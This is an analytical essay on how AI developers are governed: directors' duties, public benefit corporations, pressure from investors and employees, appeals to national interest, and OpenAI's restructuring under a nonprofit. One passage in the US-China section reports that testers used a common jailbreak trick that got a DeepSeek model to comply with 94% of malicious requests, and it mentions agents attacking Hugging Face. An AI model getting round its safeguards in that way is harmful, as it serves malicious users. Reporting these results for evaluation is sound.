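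The developer in the earlier example has a new model that finds flaws in software, and its shareholders would do better if it sold the model now than if it waited for better safeguards. If it were an ordinary company, its directors could almost certainly wait. They could argue that an attack using the model would drive away customers and bring harsh regulation, and no judge would have estimates good enough to prove them wrong. They would be in trouble only if they recorded that they had chosen to wait even though it was worse for shareholders. The law restricts the reasons directors may give much more than the decisions they may make, so directors who want to sell at once have just as much freedom.

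### Should directors put profit first?

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argues that executives are the owners' employees and should usually make as much money as they can within the law and "ethical custom". He says executives who spend the company's money on social aims are in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers without having been elected. They also probably don't know how to achieve aims such as curbing inflation, because running a company well doesn't give them that expertise. But Friedman accepts that owners may set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its managers should then pursue that purpose. He would not object in principle to an AI developer whose investors had all knowingly agreed to put safety first.

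Friedman's argument is much weaker when a company can't pay for the harm it does. In the example, selling immediately earns shareholders an extra $3.1 billion and adds $17.1 billion to the losses that outsiders can expect to bear without compensation. By his reasoning this looks like a tax, and the people paying it have even less say than shareholders. He would answer that legislators should make rules to prevent this. They would have more authority than a board, but until they act, a company that maximises profit within the rules will take the risk.

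The economist Michael Jensen objected to giving managers multiple aims. A manager told to maximise both profit and safety has no way to choose when more of one means less of the other, and can defend almost any decision by citing whichever aim it served. A board could solve this by weighting the aims, for example by counting a dollar of harm to outsiders as much as 50 cents of profit, so that there is a single total to maximise. But Jensen's objection still applies if the board keeps the weights secret or changes them for each decision, because nobody can then tell whether the board has done its job.

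Hart and Zingales would let shareholders choose the weight. They think Friedman was right about charity, since a company can pay out its profits and let shareholders give the money away. But sometimes profit and harm come from the same act, and shareholders can't undo the harm. If shareholders worry about mass shootings, a shop that stops selling high-capacity magazines may do more good than one that sells them and pays out the profits for shareholders to donate to gun control. Similarly, the developer's shareholders couldn't use an extra $3.1 billion to reverse $17.1 billion of damage.

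In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight, λ, between zero (it doesn't matter) and one (it matters as much as the shareholder's own money). The shareholder votes for the less harmful option if

λ > extra profit from the harmful option ÷ extra harm it does.

For the developer, this ratio is 3.1 ÷ 17.1, or about 0.18. Anyone who cares about a stranger losing a dollar at least as much as about losing 19 cents of their own would vote to wait. Many people probably care that much.

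However, shareholders would need to know how likely an attack is, and they would get most of their information from managers who may want to sell. At most of the leading developers, ordinary shareholders also couldn't win such a vote, because founders, trustees or a charity hold the decisive power. The people an attack would hurt may own no shares.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, doubt that business leaders will protect anyone except shareholders, even when allowed to. In 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies promised to "deliver value" to employees, customers, suppliers and communities too. Bebchuk and Tallarita regard this promise as mostly public relations, partly because it didn't appear in the companies' governance guidelines. They also looked at acquisitions of companies in states whose laws let directors consider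 the interests of groups other than shareholders. The leaders of those companies had bargained for shareholders and themselves, but made little use of their power to protect anyone else.

Leaders who are about to hand over a company have unusually little reason to care about its workers' goodwill, so this evidence may exaggerate the problem. But Bebchuk and Tallarita's explanation is that leaders have strong incentives to raise shareholder value and few to treat other people's interests as an end, and that also fits an AI company that pays its executives in shares. Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that promises of this kind will also weaken the pressure for real regulation. An AI developer with an inspiring mission could do a lot of harm if it persuaded legislators to leave safety to the company.

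### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can openly cite public benefit as a reason for their decisions, the reason that got Ford and Craigslist into trouble. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company to name a specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, and section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit against other interests, including the stockholders'.

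The same section makes the duty very hard to breach. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some sensible person could support. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a director whose shares would gain value from an early release may still vote for it. A director who has no conflict but fails to balance the interests hasn't acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

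The table applies these rules to the software example. It assumes that the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

| Decision and reason | Ordinary company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, because an attack would hurt the business | Directors protected | Directors protected |
| Wait for the public's sake, although it costs shareholders money | Directors at risk | Directors protected |
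| Sell now, because the profit seems worth the risk | Directors protected | Directors protected, if they weighed the public's interests |

Becoming a PBC therefore changes only the middle row. It protects directors who want to put the public first openly, but it doesn't require other directors to do the same.

Members of the public can't enforce the balance either. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. A hospital that lost its records in an attack might sue the developer for the damage under other laws, but it couldn't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring that claim. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2% is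 about $17 billion. Many investment funds could meet the $2 million threshold once a developer is listed. But the balance includes stockholders' financial interests, so a fund might sue because it thinks the developer is too cautious.

Outsiders might also struggle to find out what the directors have done. Delaware's section 366 only requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least once every two years, although Ebrahim writes that PBCs must report every year to shareholders and the public. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and it doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it.

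### How PBCs have turned out

A PBC's certificate can set stricter terms than these, such as treating a failure to balance as disloyalty or requiring public reports and outside certification. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) examines whether listed PBCs, all of them in Delaware at the time, use their charters to strengthen their commitment. Some showed little commitment, but those whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to include stronger terms. The study therefore suggests that inexperienced lawyers may be partly responsible for weak charters, and recommends that regulators not intervene yet. But companies that already want a strong charter may hire experienced lawyers to write it, which could also explain the pattern.

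Even a strong charter may not last. According to the study, a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary company simply by amending its charter, or it can keep the status but abandon its social goals in practice under pressure from investors.

Investors don't seem to mind PBC status. In *The Future or Fancy*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) found growing acceptance of PBCs in venture capital, which is money for young companies, though they suspect that investors treat the legal form as secondary. In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) collected data on every Delaware PBC and found that PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Some of these investors seem to care about the mission, because investment in PBCs rises when venture firms raise funds dedicated to social impact and falls after states restrict that kind of investing. Others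 may accept the status because it affects them so little. These studies measure fundraising, so they don't show whether PBCs treat the public any better than traditional corporations do.

Lawsuits provide little more evidence. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, reports very little public litigation against directors over a company's purpose. The simpler explanation is that few people can sue and those who can would probably lose, though the lack of lawsuits could also mean that directors are keeping their promises.

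### Pressure without a lawsuit

Investors can usually get what they want without going to court. Ebrahim describes how, in late 2024, they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit company. A year later, OpenAI had restructured. No director had to breach a duty for this to happen. The nonprofit could have refused, but OpenAI would then have owed investors a very large debt.

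A falling share price has a similar effect. If the price halves, a developer has to issue twice as many shares to raise the same sum for chips, and its staff's shares are worth half as much. Engineers with offers elsewhere may then leave. Directors who delay a model for safety might face all this within weeks, but the benefit of preventing an attack would never appear in anyone's accounts.

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure pushes companies to abandon social aims, even when most shareholders share those aims. Suppose a careful company is worth $100 a share and would be worth $150 if it stopped being careful. A bidder offers $120 and says that if it wins a majority, it will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $110. Each small shareholder knows that one person's decision won't affect the outcome, and $120 is better than $110, so even shareholders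 who would have voted against the bid accept it. A public-spirited buyer can't profitably do the reverse, because it would have to pay $150 a share for a company and then reduce its value to $100. A board that fears such a bid may make the company less careful before anyone bids.

Poison pills and court rulings have since made these bids much harder in the United States, so Hart and Zingales think the drift may be less serious than it was. They expect some drift to continue because so many boards share Shkreli's view of their duty. A hostile takeover is close to impossible at an AI developer controlled by founders or a charity.

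The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that AI companies will drift from their purpose even though they have limited the power of ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given large stakes in future profits to employees and computing suppliers, whom they can't replace. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and had offered them all jobs. Investors were also considering valuing the employees' equity at zero. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A few months later, employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

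The chapter considers several ways to change what employees and suppliers want:

- A company could give staff more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety. Such awards usually pay out after about three years, and the harm might appear much later.
- It could borrow through bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its social aims, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers instead of giving them shares. Few investors would buy enough of these bonds to fund a frontier developer.
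- It could issue cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own less of the company, so they would have a reason to defend the mission, but this debt also needs willing buyers.

The chapter concludes that people who think AI poses serious threats to society shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements.

This argument is persuasive about the pressure, but its prediction that governance tools "will continue to fail" goes too far. It rests mainly on one crisis at one company, and the chapter describes its account of that crisis as speculative. Employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had made a mistake. Their power can also serve a mission. Engineers who are hard to replace can refuse to work on a dangerous product, and Dario Amodei says some recruits choose Anthropic because of its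 safety practices. A governance tool can also do some good without surviving every crisis. For example, a trust or charity might make directors willing to delay a dangerous model for three months in an ordinary year, even if a revolt by the whole staff could overturn it.

### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's history shows that a mission can do little against a single determined owner. Google bought the London company in 2014, when it was small and needed money. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had then spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single corporation shouldn't control powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's leaders told staff in 2021 that the talks were over. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

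Google already owned all of DeepMind, so it didn't need a lawsuit or a hostile bid to get its way. It also funded DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019. The founders had given up their best bargaining position when they sold the company, because a buyer has a reason to accept conditions that an owner can reject. The public still benefited from some of DeepMind's work. A few months after the talks ended, DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with a large free database of its predictions. But Google could decide case by case whether to allow such releases.

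Elon Musk both owned xAI and wrote its mission. The company dropped its benefit-corporation status in May 2024, after about a year. Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that neglects its mission, which the Future of Life Institute counts as an advantage over Delaware, but that power was of little use against a company that could give up the status.

Investors may have wanted the change, since xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it. Musk was also suing OpenAI that year for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. He had a grievance to take to court because he was one of OpenAI's early funders, whereas xAI had no founding donors who could make the same complaint about him.

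## What national interest means and why developers appeal to it

A country's national interest in AI, as its government sees it, has at least four parts:

- **Military strength:** better intelligence, cyber weapons and drones.
- **Economic lead:** companies that sell abroad and make industry at home more productive.
- **Independence:** not relying on foreign suppliers who could cut off chips or models.
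- **Influence:** other countries using your technology and following your rules.

The parts of national interest can conflict. Selling American chips to China earns money and keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but it also helps China train models that its army can use. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compares these sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips, but in September 2025 China's internet regulator told the biggest technology companies to stop buying one of them, according to the Financial Times, because the government wants a domestic chip industry.

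National interest differs from public benefit in that it counts benefits to foreigners only when they serve the nation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws in software. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Those fixes also protect people in China. An American spy agency might have preferred to keep some of the flaws secret and use them.

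National interest also differs from what the current government wants. Officials speak for the country, but they can be wrong about its interests or confuse them with their own. If a government used AI to list its critics, it would help the officials in power but probably harm the country. A company that promises to serve the national interest still has to decide whether to do everything officials ask, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

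### The argument that democracies must lead

Developers usually argue in public that an American lead is good for everyone, and seldom say that they put one country first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that AI built in democracies "will lead to better technology for all of humanity" (Clark, 2025). Sam Altman has similarly contrasted "democratic AI" with "authoritarian AI", according to Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*.

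The full argument has four premises:

1. Whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. A dictatorship would use that advantage to dominate other countries and its own people.
3. A democracy would do much less harm with it.
4. China could take the lead unless democracies act to prevent it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends the first premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.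 He and Amodei both doubt that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker, because AI might find the submarines that carry them.

This depends on AI speeding up factories as well as laboratories. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a drone also needs minerals, components, energy and trained crews, and that one country could have the best model while the other had more robots. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the advantages of reaching AGI first "unspecified". Aschenbrenner does specify some, including robot factories, but they are forecasts. What models can already do gives better support to a more modest version of the premise, that a large lead in cyberattack would be dangerous.

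The second premise is the strongest. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could do the watching and policing instead. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications.

Aschenbrenner says he trusts democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes. But AI could weaken their ability to do so. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the powers he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party. With AI, a few people could operate a drone army or read everyone's messages, so a government might no longer need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. He would use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic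 adversaries". That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but he finds it harder to say which uses of autonomous weapons it rules out.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher recommends assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. That possibility is a serious problem for the argument, because a military AI system built for one president will pass to the next. Without legal limits that bind later governments, the third premise depends on the outcome of every future election.

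The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) mostly doesn't rely on the second and third premises. In it, Donald Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The official introduction promises human flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people" (White House). The plan also predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards (quoted in Asia Times). If China became a democracy, Amodei would lose his main reason for wanting to keep chips from it, but the White House's reasons would remain.

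### How far ahead the United States is

The best Chinese models are close behind. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Developers in both countries may have better unreleased models.

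Anthropic thinks China has the talent to catch up but not the chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It says Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and training their models on the answers of better ones ("distillation"). Anthropic says that if the United States and its allies stopped all this, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

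That would be a big change from three months. Washington has restricted chip sales since October 2022, and the gap is still small. Anthropic blames the loopholes, and it may be right. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, so there should soon be better evidence.

### Would a lead make anyone more careful?

Supporters of the argument admit that racing is dangerous. Anthropic writes that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would be reluctant to regulate. But it concludes that democracies need a bigger lead. Aschenbrenner agrees, because the leader could use part of its lead to pause for perhaps six months at the most dangerous stage.

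Suppose the United States is three months ahead in AI development and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after six months, during which American developers make three months' worth of progress, so they gain three extra months for safety. A complete stop would gain the same three months, but sooner. Under these assumptions, a country that refuses to fall behind can never gain more time than its lead.

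Amodei accepts this limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. A three-month lead is far shorter than the extra year or two he hopes to gain for safety research. His plan therefore needs either the much larger lead that Anthropic hopes for or an agreement with China.

A larger lead over China might not produce more caution. The nearest rival of an American developer is usually another American developer, so keeping China two years behind wouldn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from pushing each other to move faster. China might also react badly. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly objects that treating AI as a matter of national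 security helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes.

The usual reply is that one-sided restraint hands over the lead. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this argument even against Amodei's limited proposal. Amodei adds that Chinese developers would run the risks that American ones were avoiding. There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were American.

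The reply is a convincing argument against a long American pause while China continues at full speed. It is a weaker argument against a short pause, because if Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models, as Anthropic says, they would also slow down when there was less to copy. It is not an argument against a slowdown by both countries.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable because each side would fear the other was about to break it and gain a permanent advantage. Amodei wants talks on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was asking for cooperation while trying to widen the American lead, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing won't accept a deal that keeps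 it permanently in second place, and recommends that Washington threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, but they think Beijing could change its position if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments have since taken a small step, with the White House moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a footnote to his November essay.

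People can use the threat of a Chinese lead to argue against almost any restraint. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, critics said state regulation could let China take the lead. Amodei denied that the law was the real danger to American leadership. He also cites the threat of a Chinese lead to argue for export controls.

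### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google said the work was for "non-offensive" purposes. When employees found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter in April 2018 that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract.

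A few days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. They included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". This was less than the protesters had asked for. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and a company could argue that software for analysing drone footage isn't a weapon. But the list did rule out profitable work, and outsiders could notice if Google broke its promise.

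Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the update in Google's *Responsible AI*. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments that shared these values to work together. But when Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that the military would never use DeepMind's technology, according to Time magazine.

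The new principles emphasise "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress" (Google (2025)). They also refer to international law and human rights, but do not list any forbidden uses. A year later, Google said the principles still guided its work (Google (2026)).

The appeal to national interest explains at most part of Google's decision to drop its bans on weapons and surveillance. The argument about democracies is a reason to drop the weapons ban, since a democracy that needs AI to defend itself must get it from someone. It is not a good reason to drop the surveillance ban, which covered only surveillance that broke international norms. A country shouldn't need that kind of surveillance to lead the free world. Google could also have kept both bans and made an exception for the armed forces of democracies. It chose a much broader change, which also made it easier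 to compete for government contracts.

### Other companies

Meta lifted its ban on US military use of its models in late 2024. Anthropic has gone further in its statements. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first" (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic's charter commits it to a different priority, the long-term benefit of humanity, and the two are compatible only if the argument about democracies is correct.

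Commercial motives are hard to rule out here too. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it gains when Washington restricts their makers. But in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company that cared only about profit would have lobbied for the export controls and kept the customers.

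### OpenAI's programmes for foreign governments

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help governments build data centres on their own soil and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI said it would coordinate with the US government and spread "democratic AI". OpenAI's definition of that term includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

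The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where hereditary rulers govern and political parties are illegal. The plan was to build a one-gigawatt cluster of computers in Abu Dhabi that would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

| Who | What they gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers, capital and computing power | Its reputation, if a partner uses the models for repression |
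| The United States | Allies that rely on American technology | A foreign government could seize the chips |
| The partner's government | Computing at home and favour in Washington | Dependence on American chips and models |
| The partner's people | Better services and access to AI | More effective surveillance |

The United States has a clear interest in technology partnerships. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank run by Anthropic trustee Richard Fontaine, recommends them as a way of "drawing swing states more closely into the U.S. orbit" (CNAS (2025)). A partner country with a data centre at home is less independent than it might seem, because the US government can still cut off its supply of new chips.

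Whether the partner's people benefit depends on their government. There is less reason to worry about Norway, another partner, than about the Emirates. Amodei counts undemocratic countries with large data centres among the dangers of AI, because their rulers could take control of the AI inside. OpenAI could answer that if it stayed away, Huawei would build the data centre and attach fewer conditions. That is plausible, but it justifies an American presence in the Gulf more than it shows that the AI there will be democratic. A published contract letting OpenAI cut off a government for spying on its critics would be much better evidence. Anthropic isn't in a strong position to criticise, since it accepted money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025.

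### What China asks of its developers

China's government has set out its demands in public documents. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70% by 2027. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support national intelligence work.

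The Chinese state can influence a developer without owning it. It decides which services may operate, directs funds to favoured industries and can discourage companies from buying foreign chips. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and may be biased, but Chinese law would make it hard for DeepSeek to refuse the military.

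The Chinese government also says it is acting for humanity. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and called for poorer countries to share in the benefits. Like the American argument, this proposal is a bid for influence over the rules, though a farmer in Kenya who downloads a free Chinese model benefits whatever the government's motives are.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he is motivated by both national pride and curiosity. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he said China should contribute to technology rather than free ride on other countries' innovations. He also said DeepSeek set its prices to avoid both losses and excessive profits, and that it would keep publishing its models. But Anthropic sees signs that several Chinese developers no longer publish their best models.

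DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu explained his own reasons for working on AI in a September 2026 blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He thinks everyone should have open, cheap access to the most advanced AI, and fears a future in which a few technology companies control most resources. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent that. He also expects AI to match his own skills within a year, but keeps working because other companies would build it anyway. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI on the same reasoning, though the company they distrusted was Google.

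Liu was writing for himself, and he broke off a passage about communism because he worried about the censors. Neither he nor Liang can promise that DeepSeek's models will stay open if the state objects. American developers have more freedom to refuse their government, but their own arguments put that freedom at risk. Governments seldom leave strategic infrastructure under its owners' control, and Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, told China's Global Times that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business once people describe AI as deciding national security.

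## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

OpenAI has spent longer than any other developer trying to hold itself to a purpose by putting a charity in charge. The charity's board has always had the legal power to overrule the business. It used that power to dismiss the chief executive once, in November 2023, but had to take him back five days later.

### The charity and its business

OpenAI's founders registered it as a charity in Delaware in 2015. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out. Musk, an early donor, gave $38 million.

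When OpenAI added its for-profit arm in 2019, investors bought stakes with capped returns in a partnership, but only the nonprofit's directors could decide who ran it. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

This was close to the strongest form nonprofit control can take. One board ran both the charity and the business, its duty in every decision was to the mission, and investors had agreed in writing that their returns came second. But by November 2023 the board had only six members. Three worked at OpenAI, and the other three had to rely on the company's managers for much of their information about it.

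### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them. Senior colleagues, including the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the chief technology officer Mira Murati, had raised concerns about his honesty and about how he handled safety and commercialisation.

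The board was entitled to dismiss Sam Altman. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board and no vote. However, Microsoft offered every employee a job, which could have left the board with nothing to govern. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

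For a director who cared only about the mission, giving in was arguably the better choice. If the board held out, the staff would move to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. They would then build much the same models inside an ordinary company, with no charity above them. If the board gave in, the work would continue under the charity, though with a weaker board. The rule that kept most directors free of financial stakes therefore did not protect the board from this threat, which would have worked even on people who wanted no money.

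The board also made its position worse. It gave the staff no detailed reasons, so even employees who had joined for the mission couldn't tell whether the dismissal served it. It went through two interim chief executives in three days. The staff also had shares to sell, which would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. With a replacement ready and reasons it could publish, the board might have kept enough people to survive, but it couldn't have forced anyone to stay.

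Altman returned on 22 November. Sutskever and two of the three outside directors left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair. The legal structure did not change, so the charity could still dismiss the chief executive, but it was now clear that another dismissal would probably be reversed too.

### The plan to end the charity's control

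In 2024 OpenAI's leaders planned to end the charity's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with its own board. The charity would own shares in it and give money away. Investors had pushed for a change like this in the terms of that year's funding round.

Former employees, legal scholars, Californian charities and Musk all objected. Opponents argued that keeping control would serve the mission better than any sum the charity could get for giving it up. A rich charity can pay for medical research or job training, but it can't use its money to stop a company it doesn't control from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's leaders replied that the mission required far more capital than the old structure could attract.

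Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review of the plan in October 2024. She hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Her office and the California attorney general's office pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

The two state attorneys general had got further with OpenAI than the charity's own board had. Staff could defy the board by quitting, but OpenAI's leaders couldn't take the charity's assets with them if they left, and a long court fight would have put investors' money at risk. The attorneys general could also ask for concessions in return for accepting a change that OpenAI wanted to make. They have had less to bargain with since the change went through.

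The compromise still cost the charity its claim to the profits above the cap, and the mission lost its priority in ordinary commercial decisions.

### What OpenAI promised

In October 2025, Delaware announced that it would not object to the restructuring and published a list of commitments. California set out similar terms in a signed agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI put safety first and used its charitable assets for their intended purpose (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

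The table lists the main terms, numbered as in the memorandum. The last column is based mostly on a check that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026, and also includes later events.

| Term | OpenAI's promise | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | While the charity holds a special class of shares, Class N, it alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them | The charity still holds the shares |
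| 3 | The business has the same mission as the charity | No known change |
| 8 | On safety and security, directors of the business consider only the mission | The rule is in the company's certificate; how directors apply it is private |
| 9 | The charity's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can approve or refuse the business's actions on safety and security | OpenAI has not published the contract that gives it this right |
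| 10 | The SSC's chair is not a director of the business but may attend its board meetings | Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, is chair |
| 11 | The SSC can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | It has formally asked for two delays |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the charity's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
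| 17 | The business reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report by early September 2026, and apparently none since |
| 19 | The charity gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the business, weaker rights for Class N shares or a move out of the state | No known event that required notice |

The charity's power to appoint directors lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board can give up. If giving them up meant a change of control, California would get three weeks' notice, enough time to go to court but to do little else. OpenAI's planned stock market listing could also affect these rights. Not For Private Gain asks the company to confirm that the charity's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing.

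Term 8 is the strongest restriction on what directors may consider, but the directors largely decide for themselves which matters count as safety and security.

The SSC's approval right depends on a contract between the charity and the business. If the business broke the contract, the charity would have to enforce it, and most of the charity's directors are also directors of the business. It would be better if someone outside both boards could enforce the contract, or at least read it. California receives a copy and must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the public sees neither the contract nor the notices.

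The SSC's power to halt a release under term 11 goes further than an ordinary safety policy. If the committee thinks OpenAI's tests missed something, it can stop a release even when those tests show that the model is below the company's danger threshold. It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

### Who can enforce the promises

Only the attorney general of California and OpenAI's charity are parties to the memorandum, and neither can end it alone. If they disagree about it, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides. The attorney general can hire experts, at the charity's expense, to examine any change that requires notice.

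California's decision not to object was also conditional on OpenAI having given it accurate information. If OpenAI had misled the state, the attorney general could in principle reopen the matter. But the restructuring would be very hard to reverse after investors had bought and sold the shares, and a court might prefer a milder remedy.

Delaware's attorney general acts for the charity's beneficiaries, defined as all of humanity, but individuals cannot enforce either state's terms, even if they are employees, customers or people harmed by a model. The memorandum sets no fines, so if OpenAI breaks a promise, nothing happens unless an elected official decides to pursue it.

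Under the agreement, directors of the charity must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of the business four times a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations. Private meetings may let officials correct a problem before it leads to a lawsuit, but the public won't know whether anyone has raised it.

### Musk v. Altman

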